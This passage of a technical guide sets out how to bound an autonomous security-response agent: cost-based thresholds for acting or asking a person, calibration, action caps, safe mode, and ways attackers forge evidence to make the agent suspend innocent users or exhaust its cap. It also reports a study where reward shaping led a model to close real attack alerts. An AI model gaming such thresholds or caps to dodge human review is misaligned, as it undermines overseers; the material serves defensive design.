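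Time-based exemptions have the same weakness. Under SecODD's rule, the agent may propose actions during maintenance but not take them. This prevents the clock-fault lockout, but an attacker who learns the maintenance schedule can time an attack for those hours. The organisation should have people ready to approve containment during maintenance.

Defender's "Semi" automation levels for device groups require approval for some repairs, but Microsoft says that attack disruption still takes containment actions without approval at these levels, which administrators might not expect. Only "no automated response" exempts a group, and that setting also turns off automated investigation of its devices. Another program may also undo containment by mistake, for example one that regularly re-enables the accounts of all current employees.

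For most important assets, limiting the agent's automatic responses is better than exempting the assets from them entirely. The agent can block a few ports on a domain controller, or end an administrator's sessions and require a second factor, while it alerts a person who can approve stronger action. This hinders an intruder immediately without letting a false positive stop the whole company. The agent should keep monitoring these assets and raising alerts even where it may not act.

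A full exemption is easiest to justify for break-glass accounts, which the organisation needs if everything else fails. Nobody uses them for daily work, so any login outside a planned drill is suspicious and can trigger an immediate alert to several people. Administrators may log in to their regular accounts many times a day, so an intruder using one could go unnoticed for much longer.

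## Setting the confidence level for acting, asking or waiting

An agent with permission to suspend ordinary accounts still has to judge whether the evidence against an account is strong enough. Some designs set the threshold at a round number. *AgenticCyber* (Roy, 2025) describes a system that combines cloud logs, surveillance video and sound into a threat score between 0 and 1. Above 0.7 it can block addresses or suspend accounts, and below that it does nothing. It has no middle range in which it asks a person first, and Roy does not explain why the limit is 0.7. An organisation can choose a better limit by working out how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

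### The expected cost of each choice

Suppose the agent estimates that an account is under attack with probability p. It can suspend the account, ask a person, or leave the account alone and keep watching. Four costs matter:

- F is the cost of wrongly blocking an innocent user.
- M is the cost of missing an attack.
- h is the cost of having a person review the case.
- D is the damage an attacker does while the agent waits for the review.

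| Choice | Cost if there is an attack | Cost if there is none | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | F | (1 − p)F |
| Ask | h + D | h | h + pD |
| Do nothing | M | 0 | pM |

Asking has a lower expected loss than doing nothing when h + pD < pM, or equivalently when p > h/(M − D). Acting has a lower expected loss than asking when (1 − p)F < h + pD, or equivalently when p > (F − h)/(F + D). The second value is the confidence threshold for acting.

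The example company's assumed costs are $2,000 for a wrongful suspension, $50,000 for a missed attack and $50 for a review. During the day a reviewer answers quickly, and an attacker does $5,000 of damage before the answer comes. At night the wait is longer and the damage is $20,000.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing if p is below | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Ask if p is between | 0.1% and 28% | 0.2% and 9% |
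| Act if p is above | 28% | 9% |

At the 28% threshold, nearly three in four suspensions would be wrong, but acting still has a slightly lower expected loss than asking ($1,440 versus $1,450) because the attacker would probably use the delay. Even GPT-5.2, which hit the wrong target in about 31% of its containment actions in the OpenSec simulation, would clear this threshold on average.

The delay accounts for most of the result. If waiting did no damage, the threshold would be 1 − h/F, or 97.5%. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives this simpler rule for language models that can either carry out a decision or pass it to a person. The rule suits tasks such as approving a loan, where an hour's wait changes little, but it would make a security agent far too hesitant.

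The confidence threshold does not depend on M, the cost of a missed attack, which helps because M is the hardest of the four costs to estimate. The organisation needs M only to decide which alerts to ignore. It can measure how long its reviewers take and how long it needs to restore an account.

If nobody is available to review cases, the agent must either act or do nothing. Acting is cheaper when p > F/(F + M), which is 3.8% for the example company. By the same formula, Roy's fixed threshold of 0.7 would be right only if a wrongful block cost 2.3 times as much as a missed attack. That may be true for a hospital's main server but is unlikely for one employee's account.

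Each action needs its own threshold because F varies widely. Asking an innocent user for a second factor might cost $5, less than the $50 review, so the agent should never wait for approval before asking. Revoking all 2,000 users' credentials would cost $4 million at $2,000 each, which puts the threshold at 99.9%. That is still too low, because the formula includes no cost for a correct action, and even a justified mass revocation locks out innocent users.

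### What the calculation leaves out

The formulas assume that p is accurate, that a block stops the attack completely, that cases don't affect each other, and that the reviewer is always right.

Suppose instead that reviewers miss 10% of real attacks and wrongly block 5% of innocent users. Asking then costs h + p[D + 0.1(M − D)] + 0.05(1 − p)F, which comes to 150 + 9,400p dollars during the day. The agent should now ask only when the probability of an attack is between 0.4% and 16%, a narrower range than before. Unreliable reviewers make automatic action look better, but the same evidence may mislead both the agent and the reviewer.

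The cost of a review also depends on how busy the team is. An analyst who spends ten minutes on one alert leaves another unread, and the second alert may be the real attack. If this raises h from $50 to $500, the agent should ignore alerts below 1.1% confidence and act on those above 21%.

### From a flag to a probability

The agent also needs a value for p, and the accuracy of its detector is not enough to give one. On an average day, the example company's detector flags 1.8 compromised accounts and about 2 innocent ones. The probability that a flagged account is compromised is

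p = 1.8 / (1.8 + 2.0) ≈ 47%.

This probability is above both the day and night thresholds, so the agent should suspend flagged accounts. During the day, wrongful suspensions cost about $4,000, compared with $9,200 for asking about every flag and $90,000 for ignoring them. The agent should leave unflagged accounts alone because their probability is only 0.01%.

Now suppose that an attacker forges the same evidence against 20 innocent accounts a day, for example by planting false records in a log. The detector flags all of them, and the probability falls to

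p = 1.8 / (1.8 + 2.0 + 20) ≈ 8%.

The agent should now ask both during the day and at night, though only by a narrow margin at night. Suspending every flagged account would cost $44,000 a day, while asking would cost $10,200. Far fewer forgeries would change the daytime decision, since three a day bring the probability below 28%.

Each flagged account looks the same to the agent as it did before the forgeries, so an agent that has stored the figure of 47% will keep suspending accounts. The number of flags, however, has risen from about four a day to 24. The organisation should therefore recalculate p from recently reviewed cases and have the agent ask a human whenever the number of flags rises sharply.

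Evidence that an outsider can't produce restores the agent's confidence. Suppose a record of a successful login followed by a new mail-forwarding rule is 100 times as common among compromised accounts as among innocent ones, and an outsider can't cause it. Before the agent sees this record, the odds that a flagged account is compromised are about 0.08 to 1. If the record is otherwise independent of the sign that got the account flagged, it multiplies these odds by 100, to 8 to 1, or 89%. A second sign that an outsider can forge would add almost nothing.

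A forger who fails to lock anyone out still gains something, because the real intruders can work while the review is under way. An agent that asks about the forgeable evidence but acts immediately on the login record gives them less time.

### Calibration

A probability is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens. Of the accounts that an agent rates as 30% likely to be compromised, about 30% should be compromised. An organisation can check this by grouping past cases by the stated probability and comparing each group with what investigators found. It has to include some cases that the agent ignored, or it won't learn how many of them were attacks.

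Many security scores only rank alerts. An alert scored 0.8 is more suspicious than one scored 0.6, but that does not mean 80% of such alerts are attacks. Canale measured how closely scores matched outcomes using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise. Perfect predictions score 0, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. One of Canale's methods for combining alerts scored 0.24 and another 0.10. The confidence ratings that two Gemini models gave their own verdicts scored 0.25 and 0.18.

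Small models that Canale trained to sort alerts gave a confidence of 0.9 in every answer, because every training example contained that number. A rule that let the model close an alert only at 0.9 or above therefore blocked no closures. Canale suggests calculating the confidence outside the model's text, for example from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, but did not test this.

A high threshold does little if the stated confidence is unreliable. In another of Canale's simulations, an agent isolated the target whenever the model classified an alert as malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8. It took 16 actions a day, two of them wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced this to 14 actions a day, 1.3 of them wrong. If the confidence had been calibrated, at most 5% of these actions should have been wrong, but about 9% were. The simulation was short, so these rates rest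 on only two or three mistakes.

In the same experiment, closing alerts too readily left some attacks uncontained. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 of the 73 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. The automatic system took a median of 8.9 minutes but contained only 17, partly because the model closed some alerts about real attacks as harmless. The system also cut reviews from 76 a day to six. At the example company's costs, this saves $3,500 a day, less than a tenth of the cost of one missed attack.

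Training can reward a model for closing alerts it should send to a person. Canale gave a model 1 point for closing a false alarm, 0.5 for sending an attack to a person and nothing for sending a false alarm, and took away 1 point for closing an attack. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing it has an expected reward of 1 − 2p and sending it has 0.5p, so closing earns more whenever p is below 40%. The example company's costs put that limit at 0.1%. After this training, the model closed more alerts about unfamiliar attacks in every run. Canale says the reward may be the cause but this isn't proven, since a five-fold penalty for closing an attack had mixed effects.

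#### Correcting the scores

Organisations can often correct a miscalibrated score without replacing the detector. They use past cases with known outcomes to fit a curve that converts each raw score into the observed share of attacks. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve. Isotonic regression fits steps that never go down, which is more flexible but needs more data.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested such corrections on a public collection of network traffic. They counted a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the system should send an alert to an analyst when the probability of an attack exceeds 1/11, or 9%. Using raw scores from a simple statistical classifier, the system missed 23,693 attacks at a threshold of 0.5 and 32,490 at 0.7. With corrected probabilities and the 9% threshold, it missed 2,286,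 while false alarms rose from 12,959 to 20,396. The weighted total of errors was 83% lower than at the 0.5 threshold.

The experiment changed the probabilities and the limit together, so it doesn't show how much the correction contributed. The analysts were simulated and followed every recommendation. A rule meant to add protection in uncertain cases had no effect, because it applied to probabilities between 45% and 55%, which were already above the limit. The experiment is better evidence against using 0.5 or 0.7 by habit than for any particular correction.

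Confidence scores at the top of the scale need special care. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reports that a system rated a security incident as severity 3 with a corrected confidence of exactly 1.0, although the reference answer was 4. Isotonic regression had turned every high raw score into 1.0, so the corrected scores no longer distinguished the system's best cases from merely good ones.

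A probability of 1 is dangerous in the cost formula too. It makes the expected cost of a wrongful action, (1 − p)F, zero however large F is, so the agent would revoke every credential in the company as readily as it would suspend one account. The organisation should cap p at what its records support. If 1,000 past cases at the top of the scale contained no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 0.3%, so the cap should be 99.7%. At that cap, a wrongful mass revocation costing $4 million adds $12,000 to the expected cost of acting.

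Calibration also becomes less accurate over time. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of files and set its threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless ones. Over the next 11 months, it still ranked malware above harmless files almost perfectly, but in two of those months it flagged 0.35% and 0.62% of the harmless files. If the example company's detector drifted from 0.1% to 0.62%, it would flag about 12 innocent accounts a day, and p would fall from 47% to 13% even without an attack. Monthly retraining mostly kept Canale's rate close to its target. Monitoring the number of alerts would reveal drift that doesn't show up in how well the classifier ranks files.

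#### Language models' own thresholds

A language model that decides when to ask has a threshold even if nobody set one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions that depended on a prediction, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told them how accurate the prediction was likely to be. They estimated each model's threshold as the accuracy at which it would ask a person half the time. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, and two other models tended to ask even when the prediction was certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold.

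Most models also overestimated their own accuracy, in 201 of 304 combinations of model and situation. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, for an agent with the right threshold, the expected cost rises as its estimates become too high or too low. If the example company's agent adds 20 percentage points to every estimate, it will act when the true probability is 8%. At a true probability of 10%, acting costs $1,800 a case and asking costs $550, so the error wastes $1,250.

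Telling a model the costs helped only partly. GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice 65% of the time with neither cost information nor extra reasoning, and 87% with both. Another model reached 100% after training on worked examples that calculated the expected cost, but fell to about 84% without the accuracy statement because it made up an accuracy. None of the tasks involved security. Still, an ordinary program outside the model can compare two costs without error. The model is more useful for gathering the evidence that goes into p.

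### A separate limit on uncertainty

Two cases with the same probability can deserve different treatment. A detector might give 95% both to a kind of ransomware it has seen a thousand times and to a program unlike anything in its training data. *Agentic SABRE* (Kabuye, Issac and Neera, 2026), a design published in July, therefore uses one limit for risk and another for uncertainty.

Agentic SABRE has two neural networks. One examines the structure of a program file, the other how a running program uses the disk and memory. Each network assesses the same case 30 times, with a different random selection of its internal connections switched off each time. The average of the 30 results is the risk, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. If the results vary widely, the case is probably unlike those the network was trained on. A third network combines the two risks into one value, p̂,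 and the system uses the larger of the two uncertainties as σ.

The system applies these rules in order:

1. Contain the program if p̂ ≥ τ_high and σ ≤ κ_low.
2. Otherwise, ask an analyst if p̂ ≥ τ or σ > κ.
3. Otherwise, allow the program to run.

Kabuye and colleagues require τ to be no higher than τ_high, so that a program too uncertain to contain still goes to an analyst. But their reported values break this rule, because τ is 0.999999 and τ_high is 0.99. With κ_low at 0.229 and κ at 0.458, a program with a risk of 0.995 and an uncertainty of 0.3 is too uncertain to contain, but it doesn't go to an analyst either, because its risk is below τ and its uncertainty is below κ. The system would let it run despite rating it 99.5% likely to be ransomware. Anyone who copies the design should first check that τ is no higher than τ_high.

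In Kabuye and colleagues' test on 138,047 files, the system contained 2,114, sent 99,438 (72%) to analysts and allowed 36,495. It classified all but one file correctly, but at six minutes each, the analysts' reviews would take nearly 10,000 hours. The paper gives two different figures for the number of ransomware files, but on either count the system contained no more than about 5% of them. A second configuration, meant to reduce the number of files sent to analysts, sent 61 more. The uncertainty measure did help, since without it the system sent 91% of files to analysts.

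The classification result is also inflated, because different versions of the same ransomware could appear in both the training and test data. On the behavioural data, Kabuye and colleagues found that the system ranked a random ransomware sample above a random harmless one 96% of the time on an ordinary split of the data, but only 71% of the time when the ransomware families were new to it. They report that uncertainty rose for the new families, so more of those cases went to analysts, as intended.

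The detector's uncertainty was a less reliable warning when ransomware was disguised. Kabuye and colleagues made ransomware imitate the disk use of ordinary programs. At full strength, the disguise reduced detection from 88% to 82% and slightly raised the share of cases sent to analysts. At half strength, average uncertainty and the share sent to analysts both fell below their normal levels.

They did not test an attacker who tries to get a harmless program contained, and they assume that attackers can't freely forge the logs. A good forgery would look exactly like familiar ransomware, so all 30 answers would agree and the uncertainty would be low. A limit on uncertainty therefore protects against unfamiliar cases but not against convincing false evidence.

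### Waiting for more evidence

The cost calculation covers a single moment, but an agent can also look again a few seconds later. Suppose a daytime review takes ten minutes and the $5,000 of damage builds up evenly. A ten-second search of another log then allows $83 of damage if the account is compromised, or about $39 on average at p = 47%. Suspending immediately has an expected cost of $1,053, so the search is well worth the delay if it clears even half of the innocent accounts. A one-minute search would cost about $237 and would have to be more informative than the ten-second one.

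Optimal stopping, a branch of probability theory, deals with decisions about when to act. In *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2021) used it to model a defender who checks alerts and login attempts every 30 seconds. At each step, an intrusion has a 1% chance of beginning. After each check, the defender updates b, the probability that an intrusion is under way, and either waits or takes the next defensive action.

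They proved that when only one action is available, the best policy is to act if b is at least some threshold α and continue otherwise. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) had already presented this result. The defender doesn't need a complicated rule about the order in which alerts arrived, because b already contains everything relevant in the history.

Under the model's reward values, waiting can be the right choice. Each step of uninterrupted service earns 1 point, and each step under intrusion loses 10. If b is the probability that an intrusion is under way, waiting one more step is worth about 1 − 10b, which is positive while b is below 10%. An intrusion might also begin during that step, and stopping it would earn a reward. With that reward included, the defender should never act while b is below about 11%.

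When the defender takes several actions in a fixed order, each action has its own confidence threshold, which is at least as high as the one before. This result also requires, roughly, that more alerts always make an intrusion more likely. In the experiments, the defender first revokes users' certificates, then blocks suspicious addresses, and finally blocks all outside traffic. The last action needs at least as much confidence as the others because it ends the service for everyone.

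Calculating the thresholds exactly was impractical, so Hammar and Stadler had a program learn them from 10,000 simulated episodes per training run. On an imitation of a company network with 31 components, the learned policies stopped nearly every intrusion. They did much better than acting on every alert, and better than a standard method with a single threshold of 75%. The policies acted too early more often against skilled attackers, whose activity produced alert counts much like those of ordinary traffic.

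The proof assumes an attacker who follows a fixed plan. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) extends the threshold result to an attacker who adapts to the defender. But a threshold is reliable only if the probability it is applied to is accurate. In the 2021 model, only ordinary customers and a real intruder produce alerts. If someone else could trigger alerts at will, b would rise without an intrusion, and the optimal policy would eventually block all traffic.

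### When blocks accumulate

Wrongful suspensions do more harm per employee when many happen at once, because the employees have to queue for the help desk to restore their accounts. The calculations so far leave this out by treating F as fixed. The example company's help desk can restore 50 accounts an hour. If the agent suspends 20 innocent employees at once, the last one waits 24 minutes and together they lose about four hours of work. If it suspends all 2,000, the last one waits 40 hours and together they lose about 40,000 hours, so 100 times as many suspensions waste about 10,000 times as much working time.

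The organisation could raise F as the queue grows. If one more wrongful suspension costs $20,000 instead of $2,000, the daytime threshold rises from 28% to 80%. This is an improvement, but it requires a count of the agent's recent wrongful suspensions, which is usually available only after people have investigated them.

Other costs change in the opposite direction. When an attacker forges evidence against 20 accounts a day, the extra cases lengthen the reviewers' queue and give a real intruder more time to do damage. If this raises D to $25,000, the confidence threshold falls to 7.2%. The probability for a flagged account is 7.6%, so an agent that minimises the expected cost of each case would stop asking and suspend all 24 accounts, about 22 of them innocent, as the attacker planned.

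A mistake can also affect many cases at once. The 47% figure comes from days with about four flags, two of them wrong. If a faulty update flags 1,000 accounts in an hour, as false alerts about leaked credentials did to many Entra ID users in 2025, the agent will apply the same 47% to each and suspend them all. But if attackers normally control two of a company's accounts, 1,000 flags are strong evidence that the detector is faulty. An attack that large is possible, but a person should check whether it is real before the agent suspends the accounts.

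Even a well-chosen threshold does not limit the total number of mistakes. Canale set thresholds on three simulated companies to allow no more than ten false positives a day, then applied them unchanged to seven others. With the better detection methods, two to four of those seven exceeded that limit. An organisation that can tolerate only a certain number of wrongful suspensions therefore also needs an action cap.

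## Limiting the number of automatic actions and switching to safe mode

An action cap stops the agent after a set number of actions, even if the next case is above the confidence threshold. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), which discusses agents that issue refunds and change credit limits, argues that a confidence threshold cannot replace a limit on the size of an action. The threshold is based on how sure the model is and doesn't limit how much damage one mistake can do. The paper adds that limiting each action is not enough either, because many small actions can together do as much harm as a large one.

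### Choosing the cap

The example company's agent suspends about four accounts a day. If the suspensions are independent of each other and the average is steady, the number on a given day follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k suspensions is

P(k) = e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / k!

The probability of 13 or more automatic actions in a day is 0.027%, so a daily cap of 12 would interrupt normal work about once in ten years.

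| Cap per day | How often the agent exceeds it by chance | Largest share of the 2,000 accounts suspended in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Every 7 weeks | 0.4% |
| 10 | Once a year | 0.5% |
| 12 | Once in 10 years | 0.6% |
| 15 | Once in 560 years | 0.75% |

If all 12 suspensions are wrong, they cost $24,000 and the help desk can restore the accounts in about 20 minutes, compared with at least $4 million and 40 hours for all 2,000. On these figures, any cap between 10 and 15 would work.

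The cap does harm during a real large attack. If attackers hijack 30 accounts in a day, the agent suspends 12 and leaves 18 for people to decide. If each of those 18 accounts suffers $5,000 of damage while waiting for a daytime reviewer, the delay costs $90,000, and more if the reviewers fall behind. The cap is still worth having if attacks of this size are up to 40 times as common as company-wide lockouts. At night, when each wait does $20,000 of damage, that limit falls to 11 times as common.

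### What to count, and over what period

If a daily cap of 12 account suspensions resets at midnight, the agent can suspend 12 accounts just before midnight and 12 more just after. Counting over the previous 24 hours prevents this, but it also puts busy periods that a midnight reset would have split in two into a single count. With a cap of 12, the agent would then exceed the limit by chance about once every year and a half. Raising the cap to 14 reduces this to about once in 17 years.

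A patient attacker can stay under a daily cap. Twelve suspensions a day add up to 84 a week, compared with 28 in a normal week. The company can add a weekly cap of 44, which the agent would exceed by chance about once in ten years. If there were 12 suspensions a day, the weekly cap would stop the agent on the fourth day.

The agent should count the people who lose access, because one command can affect many. Blocking an address that an office of 80 people shares is one action, but it does more harm than the whole daily allowance of suspensions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) handles this with a budget. Each resource has a weight that reflects its blast radius, and the agent may act on it only if the weight is no greater than

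β_max − β_consumed

where β_max is the total budget and β_consumed is the part already used. If the budget is 12 and each affected user counts as one, the agent can't block the office's address by itself.

*Bounded Agents* deducts an action's weight from the budget before the action takes place. Otherwise two copies of an agent could each see that 11 of the 12 units were used, and both take the last one. An agent that delegates work also passes on the number of units it has already used, so it can't get a fresh budget by creating helpers.

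A percentage limit may not protect small groups. Twelve suspensions are only 0.6% of the example company's accounts, but they could include all five people on the help desk, who would then be unable to restore anyone. The company could limit the agent to suspending one help desk account a day. Google's guidance on resilient systems similarly advises against letting automation disable the services that employees need for recovery.

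### Busy days

The calculation above assumed that suspensions occur independently. In practice, a phishing email can reach hundreds of employees within minutes, and a new version of a common program can make everyone who installs it look suspicious.

Suppose the average is 16 flags on one day in 50 and 4 on the others. The overall average rises only from 4 to 4.24 a day, so a monthly report would show almost no change. But the agent has an 81% chance of exceeding a cap of 12 on each busy day, so it would exceed the cap about six times a year instead of once in ten years.

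The company would have to raise the cap to 25 to get back to one interruption in ten years, which would double the harm the agent can do in a day. Keeping the lower cap is probably better, because something unusual is happening on the busy days, and having a person look into it is worth six interruptions a year. The company should still set the cap from its own record of daily counts, because the average doesn't show how uneven they are.

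### Limits on automatic repair in computing operations

Engineers who run large computer systems have used similar limits for years. Their software automatically removes machines that seem to have failed, but a network fault can make healthy machines seem to have failed too. Removing them all would turn a brief loss of contact into an outage.

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running applications across many machines, called nodes. When a node stops responding, Kubernetes waits five minutes and then starts evicting its applications so that they can run elsewhere. According to Kubernetes' *Nodes*, it normally does this for at most one node every ten seconds. If at least 55% of the nodes in a zone (roughly, a data centre) look unhealthy, it slows to one every 100 seconds, or stops altogether if the cluster has 50 nodes or fewer. Amazon's managed version raises that cut-off to 100,000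 nodes, according to AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections*, so evictions stop in nearly all clusters when that many nodes in a zone look unhealthy.

Eureka is a directory that a company's services use to find each other. Netflix's *Eureka* describes it as critical to Netflix's infrastructure. Every 30 seconds, each service sends a heartbeat, a short message showing that it is running. Eureka normally removes a service that has sent no heartbeat for 90 seconds. But if the heartbeats in the last minute fall below 85% of the expected number, Eureka enters self-preservation mode and stops removing services. DZone's *The Mystery of Eureka Self-Preservation* says that Eureka recalculates the expected number every 15 minutes. With 100 services, the expected number is 200 a minute, so Eureka stops removing services when fewer than 170 arrive.

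Envoy, a program that distributes requests among servers, normally avoids servers that fail a health check. Envoy's *Panic threshold* explains that the program ignores these checks when fewer than 50% of the servers are available, because the rest might fail under the extra load. The administrator chooses whether Envoy then sends requests to every server or to none. If the administrator has set up a backup group of servers, Envoy moves traffic there first. Setting the threshold to 0% turns this behavior off.

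Microsoft has a limit of this kind for user accounts. Its Entra Connect software copies changes from a company's own directory to the cloud, and a mistake such as renaming a department's folder can make it delete every account in that folder. If a batch would delete more objects than the limit, 500 by default, the software stops the export before the first deletion and emails an administrator. In the newer cloud version, Microsoft's *Accidental delete prevention* puts the whole job into quarantine. A company with 2,000 accounts could lose a quarter of them without exceeding the default limit, so Microsoft advises customers to adjust it to their size.

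| System | Default limit | What happens when the system reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | 55% of a zone's nodes unhealthy | Evictions slow tenfold, or stop in small clusters |
| Eureka | Heartbeats below 85% of the expected number | Removals stop |
| Envoy | Fewer than 50% of servers available | Requests go to all servers or to none |
| Entra Connect | More than 500 deletions in a batch | The export stops before deleting anything |

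### What carries over to a response agent

All four systems treat a very large number of apparent failures as a sign that the measurement may be wrong, and a response agent should treat a sudden mass of flags the same way. If the flags arrive together, the agent can also count them before acting, as Entra Connect does, which would prevent even the first 12 wrongful suspensions.

The same numbers would not suit account suspensions, because a 55% limit would let the agent suspend 1,100 of the example company's 2,000 employees before anything changed. Slowing the agent down limits the harm only if people use the extra time to intervene. At one account every ten seconds, it would suspend all 2,000 in under six hours, and at the slower rate in a little over two days.

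Kubernetes also makes an exception when every node in one zone fails while other zones are healthy. It then evicts applications at the normal speed, because they can move to the healthy zones. The same exception would be dangerous for accounts, because suspended employees have no such alternative.

The largest difference is that an attacker can choose which accounts look suspicious, whereas nobody usually chooses which machines fail a health check. The attacker can also keep the number of accounts just below the cap or exceed it on purpose. Stopping automatic actions is also riskier for a security agent. When Eureka stops removing services, some requests go to services that are down and fail, but when a response agent stops suspending accounts, intruders can keep using the accounts they have compromised.

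### What the agent may do in safe mode

When the example company's agent tries to suspend a thirteenth account, it enters safe mode. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) proposes a safe mode in which web-browsing agents may only read, and any high-risk action fails or goes to a person. That works for an agent that books flights, but a security response agent with the same restriction would do nothing to stop intruders until someone responded.

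A better safe mode replaces disruptive actions with milder ones. The agent keeps reading telemetry and raising alerts. It can still end an account's sessions, require a second factor, slow login attempts and block an external IP address that isn't shared for ten minutes at a time. It needs a person's approval to suspend an account or isolate a machine.

At the costs assumed for the example company, asking 1,000 innocent employees for a second factor costs $5,000, while suspending them costs $2 million. The milder actions can therefore have a much higher cap, but they still need one because employees who have lost their phones will call the help desk.

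*Insuring Every Action* (2026) compares an agent whose blocked requests are replaced by milder actions with one that escalates the most serious requests to a person. The two often had the same overall results but fail in different ways, so the paper counts replaced and escalated requests separately. Separate counts would also show a security team how often safe mode had left a decision to people.

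Events other than a high number of actions should also trigger safe mode. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a circuit breaker that halts an agent and hands the incident to a person if the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same object, if its requests keep breaking policy, or if a change does not improve the problem that prompted it. For example, if the agent has suspended six accounts to stop a burst of failed logins and the burst continues, suspending more is unlikely to help. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) adds missing evidence and repeated contradictory observations to the reasons for stopping.

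#### Existing blocks

The company also has to decide what happens to accounts that the agent suspended before it entered safe mode. Releasing them all would quickly restore access for any innocent employees, but attackers could then free an account they had taken over by provoking enough suspensions to trigger safe mode. Keeping them all suspended prevents this but leaves innocent people locked out until someone reviews their cases.

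With a cap of 12, it is better to keep the blocks, since a person can review 12 cases fairly quickly. Temporary blocks should expire on schedule unless a person extends them. If the agent has already suspended hundreds of accounts because the cap was too high or missing, staff can lift the suspensions on accounts that show no sign of an intruder, and instead log those users out and require a second factor to sign back in. Most employees can then regain access without the help desk.

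### Leaving safe mode

Eureka starts removing services again as soon as heartbeats rise above the level at which it stopped. A response agent that did the same could switch repeatedly between automatic action and safe mode. With a cap of 12 suspensions over the previous 24 hours, the agent would regain authority whenever its oldest suspension was more than 24 hours old, suspend one more account, and lose its authority again. An attacker could keep the agent at the limit indefinitely and get another legitimate user suspended each time.

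Setting a lower level for leaving safe mode than for entering it prevents this. The company could let the agent leave safe mode only after 24 hours with no more than six flagged accounts, half the entry level. Ordinary days average four flagged accounts, and 89% of them meet this condition.

The exit level for safe mode has to depend on flags, even though the entry level depends on suspensions. In safe mode the agent suspends almost nobody, so its count of suspensions falls to zero within a day whether or not the problem continues. The detector keeps running, so the flags still show whether the fault or attack continues.

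When the number of flags is low, a person should be allowed to restore the agent's authority, but it should not return automatically. Otherwise an attacker could stop forging evidence for a day, wait for the cap to reset, and start again. Google recommends a "change budget" that does not refill by itself. When automation has used it up, a person must increase it or decide what else to do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents trade with each other, with full activity resuming only after the anomaly has been classified and, if necessary, contained.

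At the example company, the SOC supervisor could restore the agent's authority after finding out what caused the flags, starting with a limit of perhaps four suspensions a day. An attacker may keep the flags above the exit level to hold the agent in safe mode. In that case, the supervisor can let the agent act on other kinds of evidence again and leave the kind being forged to people.

Raising the cap permanently should take two people, and the agent's login should not have permission to do it. If staff can't reverse the agent's actions within the planned time in a rehearsal, Kang and colleagues would also withdraw its authority until a new test succeeds.

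### Attackers who trip safe mode on purpose

Attackers can exploit a cap on automatic actions by using it up. An intruder who wants to keep using a stolen account can provoke 13 suspensions elsewhere in the company, after which the agent needs a person's approval to suspend the stolen account.

Attackers already exploit protective modes in other systems. MITRE's *Safe Mode Boot* notes that they abuse Windows safe mode because security software may not start in it. Aerospace Corporation's *Subvert Protections via Safe-Mode* (2022), part of a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, warns that an attacker may push a spacecraft into safe mode because it then checks commands less strictly. The entry advises designers to consider, for every automatic response, whether an adversary could trigger it and benefit from the result.

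Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Graph*, showed that such a gain can be hard to foresee. They modelled a chemical plant where staff respond to a fault by following a safety procedure, such as switching on maintenance mode or connecting diagnostic equipment. These steps temporarily expose computers that are normally out of reach. When the model contained only cyberattacks and physical faults, no sequence of steps led to the critical failure. When they added the safety procedures, a planning program found such a sequence, and they confirmed each step on a test network connected to a simulated plant.

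A response agent's safe mode should reduce only the agent's authority. Login checks, logging and the rules on failed passwords should stay as strict as before. The company should avoid announcing the switch to safe mode where an intruder might read it, though an intruder may still guess from how long the stolen accounts keep working.

How easily an attacker can trigger safe mode depends on what the agent counts. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) observes that hiding a signal from a defence may only require jamming it, while triggering an automatic reduction in capability requires faking one. Faking a signal may be harder if the system authenticates its evidence, and easier if it relies on open sensors. An agent that enters safe mode after a certain number of failed logins has the same weakness as a system with open sensors, because anyone can generate failed logins. Counting completed suspensions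 is safer, because an attacker must first produce evidence good enough to get each account suspended.

This conflicts with Entra Connect's method of counting before acting, which stops a faulty update earlier but lets an attacker reach the limit just by triggering flags. When flags surge, a reasonable compromise is to hold back only the suspensions that depend on the kind of evidence that has surged, so the agent can keep acting on other evidence.

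#### Delaying the switch

A satellite with a broken encryption unit can't read its operators' encrypted commands, so it needs to accept an unencrypted order to switch to safe mode. Because anyone might forge that order, *Toward Secure Operation and Management (O&M) of Satellite Constellations* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a waiting period, M, to stop attackers from forcing the satellite into safe mode. The satellite reports that it has received the order and switches only if the operators don't cancel within that time. A longer M gives them more time to spot a forgery but delays recovery from a real fault.

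The delay suits a satellite because a healthy one loses nothing by staying in its normal mode while it waits. But a response agent that is wrongly suspending people does harm throughout the delay. If a faulty update flags 1,000 accounts an hour, a ten-minute wait means about 167 more suspensions. The agent should switch to safe mode at once, and a person can reverse the switch if an attacker provoked it. Huang and colleagues also note that an attacker could keep forging the order, so that operators have to keep cancelling it. Repeated switches to safe mode would cause the same problem for a security team, which is a reason to make them rare.

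#### Separate caps by action and asset

If each kind of action has its own cap, an attacker who uses up the cap on account suspensions does not stop the agent from isolating machines. Groups of users can also have separate caps, so that forged evidence against the sales department does not limit the agent's authority to act in the finance department.

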